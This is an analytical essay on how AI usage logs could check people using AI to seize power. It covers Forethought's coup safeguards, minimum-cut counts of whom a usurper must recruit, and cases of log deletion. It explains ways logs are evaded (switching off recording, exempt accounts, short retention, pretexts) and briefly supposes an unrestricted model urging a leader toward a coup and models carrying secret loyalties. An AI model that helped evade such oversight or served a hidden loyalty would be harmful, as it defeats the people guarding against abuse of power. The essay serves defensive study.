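# Access logs as a check on people who would use AI to seize power

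## What do usage logs record, and why would they matter to someone seizing power?

A log is a record that a computer system keeps of its own use. Organisations have long kept logs to find faults, send bills and investigate break-ins, and companies that run large AI models keep them for much the same reasons. Some researchers also want logs to make it harder for one person or a small group to use AI to seize power over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, includes logging among many safeguards. Its main concern is a seizure of power by a person or group that already runs an AI company, a government or part of an army.

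If an AI system logs what a usurper asks of it, someone can read the log and intervene, so the usurper has to win that person over or get around them. It is less clear whether the usurper would need to keep a whole department quiet or only the two or three people who could delete the log, alter it or leave it unread.

### What an entry holds

An access log records who got into a system and when. A usage log also records what they asked and what the system did. For an AI model, a full entry would hold the user's account, the time, the prompt (the text the user sent), the output, any tools the model called (other programs it ran, such as a search engine or a code editor) and the compute (processing) the request used.

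| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Account | r.maddox, office of the chief executive |
| Time | 14 March, 23:41 to 23:58 |
| Model | internal research model, no refusal training |
| Prompt | "Who has to approve changes to the training code for the defence model? Draft a reason each of them would accept." |
| Output | four names, each with a draft message |
| Tools called | staff directory (search), code repository (read only) |
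| Compute used | 61,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) |

Maddox may be preparing to tamper with a model that the army will use, or she may be an impatient manager pushing through an overdue repair. A reader can't tell which from the entry, and the access log alone would show even less: an account, a time and perhaps the name of the model.

Whoever runs the model normally holds the log. For a public chatbot, that is the AI company. When a business uses a model through a cloud provider, the provider may hold some of the record, and the business may keep its own. A government that runs a model on its own machines could hold the only copy. When an AI company's own staff use its models, the company holds the log, so the people who look after it work for the chief executive.

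In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced AI systems internally first, and never to release some of them. The strongest models would then have the fewest users, all of them insiders.

### Why a usurper has needed other people

The case for logging starts from the observation that nobody holds power alone. Forethought argues that even a dictator relies on soldiers to apply force, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, work slowly or tell others. Raising a private army would have taken so many people and so much time that the authorities would have noticed. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, Davidson adds that dependence on supporters limits how openly a leader can grab power. A head of state who wants to remove the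 checks on the office, he says, has to find an ideology and a series of justifications that supporters can rally behind.

AI could do the work for which a plotter now needs supporters. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and AI systems could replace the officials who might leak a plan and the engineers who might refuse to build it. Stix and colleagues also argue that an AI-enabled coup might take only a small group, whereas a traditional one takes many conspirators. These scenarios assume AI systems that are better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. In April 2025, Forethought researchers judged that AI was still too limited to give a plotter much help.

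The number of active plotters in a coup has sometimes been tiny. Forethought cites a 1981 coup in Ghana carried out by ten soldiers and a 1967 coup in Dahomey carried out by sixty. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, argues that soldiers don't want to fight each other and so side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters capture a radio station and announce that the army is with them, and the absence of resistance seems to confirm it. On this account, a tenth of an army can prevail over the rest if the rest can't find out what their colleagues really think. So "many cooperating people" is partly a misnomer. Usurpers have needed a few people to act and many more to stand aside, and evidence that reaches the bystanders early enough could matter as much as a refusal by those asked to act.

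Safeguards against AI-enabled coups try, in effect, to make a usurper depend on other people again. A log does this through the people who read it and could recognise misuse. If a reader would otherwise raise the alarm, the usurper needs that person to knowingly cooperate or keep quiet. A given log might create two hundred such people, two, or none, depending on details that the general argument doesn't cover.

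### What the Forethought authors propose

Forethought's main logging proposal addresses a weakness in the other defences. AI companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and they run monitoring software that can intervene in real time. Both work best when a single session reveals the user's intent, but preparation for a coup may not look suspicious in any one session. Planning how to weaken a legislature can resemble ordinary lobbying, and looking for a hole in a military network is also the first step in fixing it. Forethought therefore recommends asynchronous logging and review, in which the company stores the activity and reviewers later look for patterns in it, using information about each user's role and duties. Maddox's question about approvals would look more suspicious if she had spent the previous month asking how a model might hide its behaviour from auditors.

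A second proposal concerns the versions of models that companies keep with few or no safety restrictions, which would be the obvious choice for someone trying to seize power. The authors suggest that staff should reach these models only through an interface that logs and monitors every request. Alternatives are to require several people's permission for access, or to avoid training such models. The interface can log only the requests that pass through it, so it would miss someone who copied a model's files to another machine and used it there. The authors also note that technical staff often fine-tune models, which means training them a little more for some purpose, and that any fine-tuning could produce a model that no longer keeps to its original rules. They call for more research on this and don't claim to have a solution.

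They also want companies to log and review their own staff's use of AI for signs that someone has tried to give a future model a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person. These logs might also cover activity on researchers' own computers and the written reasoning of AI systems that help build new models. They want several parties to monitor the use of powerful hacking tools, since a person who finds a flaw could quietly exploit it. They would share logs and transcripts from AI that gives strategic advice with several trusted parties, so that no single holder could hide an entry.

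The authors argue for these recommendations but offer no trials or estimates of how often a reviewer would catch anything. The largest difficulty, which they acknowledge, is that security has to hold against the most senior insiders. A chief executive could demand unmonitored access by citing productivity or legal liability, a head of state could do so by citing national security, and employees would find it hard to stop either of them. The authors concede "a real risk that a powerful leader could remove many of these mitigations".

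One of their replies is that some safeguards lie outside a leader's sole control. A government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service alone, and a company cannot abolish government oversight. Another is that a safeguard that costs little and has a well-known justification is awkward to remove without explanation. Most relevant to logs, they suspect that many potential usurpers are opportunists, who would act if they found themselves with the means but would never go to the trouble of assembling them. They imagine a leader who starts to think about a coup only after an unrestricted model points out that seizing power is the best way to achieve the leader's existing goals, and who then gets a plan with plausible deniability built in. Davidson makes a similar historical claim in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that military coups have been common when people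 could get away with them.

This is plausible, but it supports some safeguards better than others. Keeping an unrestricted model away from the leader removes the opportunity, while a log only makes the opportunity riskier to take. The opportunist may also escape the log without ever planning to. If a chief executive has monitoring switched off to keep legal work confidential and first considers a coup two years later, the executive no longer has to do anything suspicious to avoid being logged. The reply therefore holds only for logs that stay on even when there are innocent reasons to turn them off.

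### Stopping, deterring and proving

People who recommend logs tend to want them for up to three purposes, and evidence that logs serve one purpose does little to show that they serve the others.

A log can help stop an attempt under way if somebody reads the entry and cuts off access, or warns an authority that can intervene, before the usurper has what they need. Forethought acknowledges in a note that review after the fact helps much only when a usurper needs a large number of harmful responses from the model. Designing a secret arsenal would take months of requests, so a reviewer who is a week behind could still catch it. Ordering armed robots already in service to surround a parliament takes one request. Forethought concludes that the military should not deploy AI systems until they are far more robust, because a single bad response there might be enough.

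A log can also deter, and it may do so without ever being read, as long as the usurper believes that someone would read it and act. How much it deters depends heavily on the person, as some made-up numbers show. Someone who would have an even chance of success without the log, and for whom winning is nine times as good as failing is bad, would find the attempt worthwhile until the log had an 80 percent chance of defeating it. If the same person gave winning and failing equal weight, the attempt would only break even without the log, and any real prospect of exposure would make it not worth trying. Actual plotters don't calculate like this, but the gap between the two cases is why the argument about opportunists matters so much, since if opportunists are rare, deterrence needs a log that almost never fails.

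In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that companies could deposit copies of their AI models with a secure outside body, so that nobody could delete the evidence of a secret loyalty and investigators could test the models again years later with better methods. The same reasoning would apply to a copy of a log kept out of a plotter's reach, which would leave the plotter unsure what future readers could find.

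The third use of logs is as proof after an attempt to seize power. If the attempt fails, a log can show who took part and clear people who are wrongly accused. If it succeeds, the log is worth very little, because the usurper now appoints the prosecutors and probably controls the archive. If Singh is right about why soldiers fall into line, proof that the new ruler broke the law does not help either, because the soldiers' choice never depended on who was in the right. In the past, a public that learned the truth still had some leverage. Davidson mentions an episode in Ghana in which widespread discontent led a military government to hand back power. But strikes work because the ruler needs the strikers, and AI systems that could do their jobs would remove that leverage, making coups easier and proof after the event less valuable.

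An exception is a slow takeover, in which an elected leader dismantles the checks on the office over years. There may be no single day on which such an attempt succeeds, so evidence of one illegal step can reach a court while the court is still independent enough to prevent the next.

### Six steps from an act to a response

A log can stop an attempt only as part of a response path, the chain of people and systems through which a recorded act leads to an effective response. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, a post about AI systems that misbehave on their own, divides monitoring into logging, analysis and enforcement. A finer division is more useful when the adversary is a human who may outrank everyone in the chain. In Maddox's case, six things have to happen.

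1. **Recorded.** The system makes an entry when she sends the prompt. It makes none if she uses an exempt account or a copy of the model on another machine.
2. **Kept intact.** The entry survives, unaltered, until someone looks for it. Routine deletion can destroy it as thoroughly as a conspirator can.
3. **Read.** A person looks at it, perhaps because software has picked it out from the rest.
4. **Recognised.** The reader sees that the request may be part of something illegitimate, which in this case requires knowing what Maddox's job is and what else she has asked.
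5. **Acted on.** The reader, or someone the reader tells, takes a step that could stop her, such as cutting off her access or going to an authority outside the company.
6. **Acted on in time.** That step takes effect while it can still change the outcome.

If each of the six steps worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole path would work about 53 percent of the time. Assuming independence is generous, because a usurper needs only one step to fail and can target the weakest. A chief executive who installs a loyal head of security may have compromised the second, third and fifth steps at once.

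## How many people does a log force a usurper to recruit?

The number of recruits a usurper needs is the size of the smallest group whose cooperation would break every response path. A recruit is a person whose knowing cooperation or silence the usurper must obtain. If even one path stays open, the recorded act can still lead to a response, so the usurper needs somebody on each path and will prefer people who are on several. Network theorists call this smallest group a minimum cut. The size of a security department is a poor guide to the number of recruits, because forty people may work with a log while the usurper needs only one of them.

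### Drawing the paths

To find the number, we can draw a diagram with the recorded act at one end, an effective response at the other, and everyone the evidence has to get past in between. These people include the analyst who reads the log, the manager the analyst would report to, and any custodian, meaning a person with the technical power to switch off, alter or erase the log. Custodians count because the evidence gets past them only if they leave it alone.

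The usurper does not belong on the drawing. Any path that needs the usurper's approval, or that runs through someone who is in the plot from the start, has already failed. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive who, along with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next AI system. If one of those researchers also maintains the log, every path through that log fails before the executive recruits anyone else.

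A usurper doesn't need to recruit anyone to get past a log that nobody reads, or whose readers wouldn't act on it, because no response would follow. This is true even if a company keeps ten perfectly secure copies in ten cities, so better security wouldn't raise the number of recruits needed.

Suppose that Maddox, the aide in the sample log entry, really is plotting, and that her company keeps a single copy of its usage log. Two administrators, Okafor and Lind, can each erase it. Five analysts read it, and all five report to Varga, the head of security, who alone can cut off an account. That makes five paths, one for each analyst, and all of them run through Okafor, Lind and Varga. Maddox therefore needs only one recruit, who could be any of those three. Recruiting four of the analysts would not be enough, because the fifth could still report her to Varga.

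She can also choose among those three. If each had a one in five chance of being willing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one was willing would be 49 percent. A second administrator with full powers, perhaps hired to cover Okafor's holidays, has made the log less safe.

The company could instead require Okafor and Lind to approve any deletion together. Maddox would then have to recruit both to erase the log, since either could refuse. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) describes the same precaution at nuclear sites, where a two-person rule keeps anyone from being alone wherever a single insider could cause a catastrophe. He notes that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a rule of three. At Maddox's company, though, the change would not raise the number of people she needs, because she can still go to Varga.

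A reporting path that avoids all of these people does raise the number of recruits Maddox needs. Suppose the company sends every entry, as soon as the system makes it, to an outside body with its own reader, who takes suspicious cases to a regulator with the power to intervene. Maddox now needs two recruits, one from inside the company (Okafor, Lind or Varga) and one who is either the outside reader or the regulator's official.

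This holds only if the entry gets made. If Okafor can stop the recording at its source, no entry reaches the company's copy or the outside one, and Maddox again needs to recruit only Okafor. A custodian who can quietly exempt Maddox's account from logging has the same power, however many copies the company distributes.

### A check on the count

Menger's theorem, which Karl Menger proved in 1927, gives another way to find the number. In a network like the one above, the smallest group that breaks every path is exactly as large as the largest collection of paths that have no person in common. If three paths share nobody, one recruit can break at most one of them, so the usurper needs at least three. It is harder to prove that the usurper never needs more recruits than there are paths in that largest collection.

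The theorem helps settle disputes about a particular log because neither side has to search through every possible conspiracy. A company that claims its log would force a usurper to find three recruits can prove it by pointing to three paths with no shared members. A critic can refute the claim by naming two people who together could break every path.

When each response path is a chain of individuals, the number of people a usurper must recruit equals the number of separate paths, meaning paths with no one in common. This can fail for committees. If a five-member board needs three votes to intervene, a usurper has to recruit three members to block it. But any two groups of three members overlap, so the board provides only one separate path, and counting separate paths would understate the protection. A board that can act only by unanimous vote is far weaker, since one recruit can block it.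 For committees, it is safer to find the smallest group whose recruitment would leave no way to respond.

Counting the people a usurper would have to recruit is a useful test of real proposals. Forethought wants AI companies to share information about how people use their systems with four groups: a significant number of the company's employees, officials in the executive branch, legislators from all major parties, and expert bodies such as AI safety institutes and auditors. If members of each group could start an effective response without the others, the usurper would have to recruit at least four people. But if one team at the company compiles and redacts what all four groups receive, the usurper needs to recruit only the head of that team. Forethought also says that auditors need enough access to check whether the shared information is accurate and the redactions appropriate, which would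 let them get evidence without relying on the team. If the usurper is the head of state, sharing information with officials in the executive branch may not increase the number of recruits needed, because those officials already work for the usurper.

### Readers who may not look

So far we have assumed that every reader of the log is certain to notice what a usurper is doing and act on it. Real readers are not certain to do so, and a usurper may decide not to recruit some of them and accept the risk that they will act.

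Suppose a reader sees the relevant entry in time with probability *l* and, having seen it, takes a step that works with probability *a*. The chance that this reader stops the usurper is *l* × *a*. With *n* such readers who behave independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *l* × *a*)ⁿ

If ten readers independently look at a log with probability 0.05 and act on it with probability 0.3, each has a 1.5 percent chance of responding, and the chance that at least one will respond is about 14 percent. A single reader who looks with probability 0.9 and acts with probability 0.8 has a 72 percent chance of responding. It would take about 84 of the less attentive readers to match that chance.

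A usurper who will accept a 20 percent risk therefore has to deal with only the one person and can ignore the other ten. If the company employs all eleven, the number of people the usurper must recruit depends on how much risk the usurper will accept.

| Risk of a response the usurper accepts | Recruits needed | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 (the attentive reader and seven others) | 4.4% |
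| 10% | 5 (the attentive reader and four others) | 8.7% |
| 20% | 1 (the attentive reader) | 14% |
| 50% | 1 (the attentive reader) | 14% |
| 80% | 0 | 76% |

The bottom row applies to the gambler from the earlier discussion of deterrence, who had a 50 percent chance of success without the log and would be deterred only if the log had at least an 80 percent chance of defeating the attempt. The gambler would go ahead even with all eleven readers in place.

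Past coups give a rough idea of how much risk plotters will accept. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, an online analysis of a coup dataset, counts 491 attempts, of which 245 (49.9 percent) succeeded. In *When Coups Win*, an economics working paper, Capozza argues that this rate tells us about the plotters rather than the governments they attack. In his model, plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, so a success rate near one half reflects the balance of risk and reward they will accept. A usurper who balks at a 20 percent risk seems cautious by comparison.

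The comparison somewhat overstates the risk of exposure a usurper would accept, because a coup can fail for many other reasons. Someone who would accept an even chance overall, and whose plan already has a 40 percent chance of failing for other reasons, would accept only about a 17 percent chance of being exposed by the log. A count of attempts must also miss many plots that somebody reported before they began, and a log would have most of its effect at that stage. So the historical record doesn't settle whether 20 percent is the right threshold, but it does make a threshold of 5 percent hard to believe.

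By the same arithmetic, a large enough group of inattentive readers also forces a usurper to recruit. A usurper who accepts a 20 percent risk can ignore up to fourteen of them but must recruit every additional one. Thirty such readers, with no attentive colleague, would force sixteen recruits. If the formula held, a company could protect itself by having many readers who rarely check the log.

### When readers are not independent

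The formula assumes that readers' lapses are independent, which is seldom true of people in the same organisation. The ten inattentive readers might still look one time in twenty, but all at once, because they only open the log during an occasional company review. Each reader would be as likely to respond as before, but the chance that anyone responds would fall from 14 percent to just under 5. Adding readers could not raise it above 5 percent, because nineteen times out of twenty nobody would be looking. A usurper who had to recruit sixteen of the thirty readers would now need to recruit none.

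A usurper can also exploit what the log's readers have in common. Bunn observes that a security system, unlike one that protects against accidents, has to withstand intelligent people who may think of something its designers didn't. If Maddox knows when the reviews take place, she can make her requests between them.

Researchers have studied repeated checks by different people, but in settings far from political conspiracy. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, works through the same formula. If one checker catches a fault 70 percent of the time, two equally good checkers will catch it 91 percent of the time, and three will catch it 97.3 percent of the time. She cautions that people who duplicate each other's work are rarely independent. If they know somebody else will also check, they may try less hard, which psychologists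 call social loafing, or occasionally try harder.

In Cymek's two experiments, volunteers searched images resembling mammograms for rare targets, either alone or in pairs who worked one after the other. When the later inspector couldn't see the earlier one's marks, neither reduced their effort. When the marks were visible, later inspectors spent less time searching than earlier ones. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone. In one block of trials with visible marks, the pairs found about 67 percent of the targets, compared with the 63 percent she calculated for two independent inspectors.

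An earlier study of hers, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), was less encouraging. Participants watched over an automated system while doing other tasks. Those who shared the monitoring with a partner, and expected only the pair's performance to count, each found 25 percent fewer failures than people who monitored alone, and the pair's combined total was no better than one person's. Pairs did better than one person when they expected feedback on their individual work. Most people who review logs have other duties, so this experiment probably resembles their work more closely than the image searches do. Ten analysts who share a log and get no individual feedback could catch little more than one analyst would.

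Security planners had a similar argument about guards at American nuclear plants after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards might reduce security. In one of his models, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. On those figures, two guards together are 84 percent effective, five are 56 percent effective and six are useless.

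Bunn replied that the result depends heavily on the assumed loss. If each added guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting 0.15, the total climbs to about 92 percent at five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, the total reaches nearly 100 percent and stays there well beyond fifteen guards. He noted that nobody had published data on which curve is right, and that military-style exercises could supply some. The same data is missing for people who read AI logs, so a company that adds readers without testing them can't know where it is on the curve.

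Sagan's concern about insiders also applies to logs. A larger guard force is more likely to include someone working for the attackers, as Bunn agrees, but it can also post guards in pairs, and one traitor among twenty matters less than one among five. For a log, the effect of adding people depends on how their jobs are arranged. If everyone must do their job before a response can happen, each added person is another whom the usurper could recruit to block it. But if any one of them can start a response, a single traitor can't prevent it, and adding people forces the usurper to recruit more.

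### The risk of asking

Once the usurper knows whom to recruit, somebody has to ask them, and any of them may report the request. If each of three people would report it with probability 0.5, independently of the others, all three stay silent only 12.5 percent of the time. To ask all three and keep the risk of exposure below 20 percent, the usurper would have to be about 93 percent sure that each one would stay silent.

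Asking someone for help also creates much better evidence than a log entry does. Maddox's question about approvals could have come from an impatient manager, but a request to delete that entry, or to say nothing about it, is harder to explain. The log may prompt such a request even if nobody has read it.

Asking the wrong person for silence can therefore be riskier for the usurper than leaving them alone. An inattentive reader has a 1.5 percent chance of stopping the usurper if nobody approaches them. If they would report an approach half the time, asking for their silence raises that chance to 50 percent. The attentive reader, who has a 72 percent chance of stopping the plot, might be worth approaching at those odds, but not for the usurper in the table who accepts a 20 percent risk. That usurper would have to deal with the reader another way, such as by dismissing them or giving the post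 to someone much more trustworthy.

A careful usurper would choose the group most likely to keep quiet, which may not be the smallest. Suppose Okafor could switch off recording alone but would report the request half the time. Lind, who can erase the company's copy, would report it one time in ten, and the outside reader would report it one time in five. Maddox does better to ask Lind and the outside reader, who will both stay silent 72 percent of the time if they decide independently, than to ask Okafor. The minimum cut is the fewest people she needs to recruit, but she may prefer to recruit more.

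The usurper has some control over these probabilities. The figure of one half is more realistic for a stranger with a conscience than for a friend with a career to protect. A chief executive can spend a year promoting loyal people before asking anything of them, or test their reaction with a remark that could pass for a joke.

### People who never learn that they helped

A recruit cooperates knowingly, but a usurper can sometimes break a path without recruiting anyone. If Maddox tells Lind that old logs cost too much to store, and Lind deletes them in good faith, the path is broken and Lind has nothing to report. An analyst who believes Maddox's story about an overdue repair has likewise done everything the job required. Where a convincing pretext exists, the minimum cut overstates how many people the usurper must recruit. Dismissing a reader has the same effect if the replacement is easily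 influenced or never arrives.

Errors can also hurt the usurper, whose decisions about whether to go ahead and whom to approach depend on how closely they think people read the log. Suppose the usurper wrongly believes that the ten inattentive readers each look half the time instead of one time in twenty. The chance that at least one of them responds then seems to be about 80 percent. A usurper who accepts a 20 percent risk would conclude that they had to recruit nine of the ten, when in fact they needed none, and would either give up or start a round of extremely dangerous conversations.

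A junior employee who wrongly believes that someone reads the log may never find out. The head of the company can ask, and may have approved the budget that left nobody time to read it. Some plotters make the opposite mistake and badly underestimate their risk of failure. The coup dataset records thirteen attempts in Venezuela and no successes. People who go ahead against such odds may not be weighing the risks as deterrence assumes they will.

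### How much a small count is worth

Sceptics can argue that a log forces a usurper to recruit very few people, or none. Inside a single organisation, warnings from the log tend to pass through the same few senior people, so the usurper usually has to recruit one of them at most. That person often owes their job to the usurper and so is unlikely to report the plan, and a good pretext may make recruitment unnecessary. AI could also replace the people who would otherwise need recruiting. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of a government AI project gradually replaces his human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. If he did the same with the people who keep and read the log, he would have nobody left to recruit.

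Optimists can accept that the count is small and still argue that even one recruit makes a large difference. A plan that exists only in the usurper's head can't leak. If it needs one recruit, who would report it half the time, it has a 50% chance of leaking before it starts, and all further recruits together can raise that chance by at most another 50 percentage points. Forethought's opportunist, who drifts toward a coup because the means are at hand, may be especially unwilling to propose it to a colleague. The usurper also can't be certain of having found every way the log could be read, since an employee may have kept a copy or a regulator may have arranged for a reader unknown to the company's staff.

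The optimists' argument depends on that figure of one half. If each recruit would report the usurper only one time in ten, the first adds little risk to the plot, and the log would have to force the usurper to recruit seven people before the chance that they all stay silent fell below one half. Few organisations could arrange seven separate paths, and a leader who appoints everyone on them could make a report even less likely. One outside reader who would report an approach half the time raises the chance of a report about as much as seven loyal subordinates, provided that nobody inside can stop the recording at its source. A company that wants its log to restrain its own leaders therefore gains much more from one reader who answers to nobody inside it than from a sixth analyst under Varga.

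## Who can delete, alter or switch off a log?

Having an outsider read the log forces a usurper to recruit more people only as long as nobody inside can stop the logging, and on most computer systems somebody can. People with administrator rights can change how a system works and what other accounts may do on it. An administrator who sets up logging can usually turn it off again, and one who clears full disks can also clear the disk that holds the log. Organisations need administrators because systems break and someone has to repair them.

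The power to switch off a log is more dangerous than the power to erase it, because an erased entry may survive in another copy, but nobody can recover an entry the system never made.

### Counting the custodians

More people can usually tamper with a log than those whose job is to look after it. Anyone whose account can grant permissions can give themselves permission to erase the log, and anyone who can reset that person's password can get into the account and do the same. If the log is stored on a cloud provider's machines, some of the provider's staff can also tamper with it.

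Companies delete old log entries because storage costs money and because a store of people's private prompts is a liability. Once the retention period runs out, the usurper needs nobody's help to get rid of the evidence. A short period also limits what a reader can piece together. If Maddox's preparations take six months and the company keeps entries for thirty days, a reader can never see more than about a sixth of that period at once. Anyone who can shorten the retention period is therefore a custodian, and a request to shorten it sounds routine.

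A second copy of a log helps only if the people who can erase it are different from those who can erase the first. If Okafor and Lind could each erase every copy, Maddox would need only one of them to do it, even if there were five copies.

Two-person rules need the same scrutiny, because one person may be able to get around them. Whoever administers the software that enforces a rule may be able to suspend it alone. Many organisations also keep an emergency account whose holder can skip the usual approvals. And a rule that covers deleting logs may not cover turning recording off.

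| Arrangement at Maddox's company | Custodians she needs to erase an entry | Custodians she needs to stop new entries |
|---|---|---|
| One copy; Okafor or Lind can erase it or stop the recording | 1 | 1 |
| One copy; both must approve a deletion | 2 | 1 |
| Two copies, both under Okafor and Lind, either of whom can erase them | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies, the second with an outside custodian | 2 | 1 |
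| The same, and Okafor and Lind must both approve any change to the recording | 2 | 2 |
| Any of these, once the retention period has passed | 0 | as above |

The table assumes that nobody is already in the plot and nobody falls for a pretext. The right-hand column should matter most to a usurper who plans ahead. In the second and fourth arrangements, one recruit is enough for anything Maddox has not done yet, although the table seems to show that two are needed.

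### An instruction to leave no record

An American case from 2025 involves an alleged order of this kind. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up by executive order that January, was seeking access to computer systems across the federal government. Daniel Berulis worked on cloud systems at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a small agency that investigates unfair labour practices. On April 14 he sent Congress a sworn declaration. Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025) consists of that declaration and a letter from his lawyers.

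Berulis declared that on March 3 a manager passed on an instruction to create accounts for DOGE outside the standard procedure, with no logs or records of the accounts. They were to have the highest level of access, above that of the agency's own chief information officer. The agency already had auditor roles that could read but not make changes, but the suggestion that DOGE use them was not open to discussion. Berulis could hold his own highest permission for an hour at a time, after giving a reason and getting approval. He compared his access to running a company in part of a building, and DOGE's to owning the whole building, including the security cameras. If he is right, the new accounts gave DOGE more authority over the agency's systems than any existing custodian had.

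The instruction, "No logs or records made of the accounts", could refer to the paperwork for creating the accounts or to everything their users did. NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025), the first news report on the case, interpreted it as a request not to log the team's activities. Berulis learned of the instruction secondhand, and he wrote that he didn't have enough access to tell which accounts DOGE had used.

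Berulis declared that two days later he found a large gap in the records of recently created network resources, and a monitoring tool that was off. He was suspicious partly because records that nobody had switched off showed that about ten gigabytes had left the agency's case management system, and that the cloud bill had risen 8 percent in a month with no new resources to explain it. Some of the gaps could have an innocent cause, since the agency's internal monitoring was immature and its network team blamed "misconfigured or missing tools" for its failure to analyse the outgoing traffic. Berulis conceded that the missing logs made it impossible to prove exactly what had left.

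In late March, the agency's head of security decided to report the matter to US-CERT, the federal team that investigates cyber incidents. Berulis declared that on April 3 or 4 both men learned that instructions had come down to drop the report. He then went to Congress. He told Krebs on Security (2025) that he was preparing to ask Microsoft, which ran the agency's cloud, what it could see of the accounts when he lost his own administrator access. Microsoft's records, if it has any, would be a copy outside the agency's control.

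The agency denies all this. Its spokesman, Tim Bearese, said DOGE had neither asked for nor received access and that an internal investigation had "determined that no breach of agency systems occurred". NPR reported that internal documents corroborated Berulis's account and that eleven technical experts had reviewed it.

In May 2025 the agency confirmed that its inspector general, an internal watchdog, was investigating, according to FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach* (2025). The agency cited the open investigation when it refused FedScoop's request for documents about the events. The investigation was still going on fourteen months later, according to a Wired article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026).

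The open inquiry also limited the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, in its review of DOGE's access at the agency. GAO left out everything before April 16, 2025, to avoid overlapping with the inspector general, so its review did not cover Berulis's allegations, which concern March. GAO's *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026) covers only April 16 to July 25, when two DOGE team members were formally assigned to the agency. They asked for access to seven personnel systems and the agency approved two of the requests, but officials said that neither person ever collected a laptop or activated an account. GAO checked the sign-in logs of their main network accounts and found no sign-ins.

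The agency deleted the pair's accounts on the two personnel systems in August 2025, before GAO's auditors asked to see them, so GAO had to take the agency's word for how much access they carried. Officially, one of the two could create other users' accounts and purge documents. Wired wrote that the deletion had also removed the records of what DOGE members accessed and when. GAO's claim is narrower, and the deleted accounts were not the ones that Berulis described. Closing the accounts of people who have left is good practice, but here it kept auditors who arrived months later from verifying what those people had been able to do.

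American law requires federal agencies to tell the Archivist of the United States about any actual or threatened unlawful deletion of their records, according to the National Archives' *Unauthorized Disposition of Federal Records*. This relies on agencies to report themselves, although the National Archives also accepts reports from journalists and private citizens.

### Orders to erase

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and parliament voted it down within hours. Officials and military commanders had been using secure phones that ran through a server at the Presidential Security Service, which guards the president. Kim Dae-gyeong, a former head of the service's support division, testified that Yoon had ordered the deletion of commanders' phone records, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Said, 'Can't We Just Fire a Gun Once to Prevent Arrest'*.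 The order came after the event, and not everyone who received it obeyed.

Yoon could command the service but could not work the server himself, so he had to ask. Asia Business Daily's *Park Jongjun, Former Presidential Security Chief, Acquitted in First Trial* reports that Park Jong-jun, who headed the service, put him off by saying the information would be erased automatically. A court later treated this reply as, in effect, a refusal. Financial News' *Former PSS chief Park Jong-jun acquitted in first trial* (2026) adds that Park also declined to cooperate when his deputy, Kim Seong-hun, asked for the commanders' data to be deleted. Neither refusal seems to have required open defiance, and an official who doesn't want to destroy evidence can point to a routine, just as a usurper can.

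The service did carry out a different deletion on December 6, when it remotely erased secure-phone data linked to Yoon, to a deputy director of the intelligence service and to the Seoul police chief. Prosecutors charged Park with destroying evidence, but the court acquitted him in May 2026. The intelligence official's phone screen had appeared in the press and exposed the president's phone ID, and the judges accepted that deleting accounts was a reasonable security measure. Park went along with this deletion, which came with a security reason, but stalled over the other request, which looked like a cover-up.

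Police later obtained the server itself, including all call records from March 2024 onward, according to Asia Business Daily's *Police Complete Acquisition of Secure Phone Server in Insurrection Case*. Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Says "What Is Kim Keonhee?... You Should Call Her 'First Lady'"* reports that Yoon argued at his trial that nobody had deleted the records. But in January 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced him to five years on several charges and accepted that he had directed steps to keep investigators from the secure-phone records, according to KLawGuru's *Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to 5 Years for Blocking a CIO Arrest* (2026). In July the Supreme Court made a seven-year sentence final.

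On the same day, a lower court sentenced Kim Seong-hun to five years in prison. His charges included ordering the deletion of three commanders' call logs on Yoon's instructions. *Presidential Security Service executives receive prison terms at the first trial* (Choi, 2026) reports acquittals on some counts only for the most junior of the four defendants. The courts were free to convict because the seizure of power had failed. Park may also have guessed, a few days after martial law collapsed, that it wasn't worth going to prison for the president. The case is therefore weak evidence of how custodians would behave if a leader's seizure of power were succeeding.

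In the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s, officials who deleted records overlooked a copy. Members of the US National Security Council staff had secretly arranged arms sales to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. When the scheme began to come out in November 1986, the national security adviser, John Poindexter, and his aide Oliver North deleted thousands of messages from the White House's internal email system. North later told Congress he had believed that deleted messages were gone for good. But the system also wrote to backup tapes, and staff at the White House Communications Agency, which ran it, had kept tapes from that month that they would normally have reused. The Tower Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, quoted the recovered messages at length in its report the following February.

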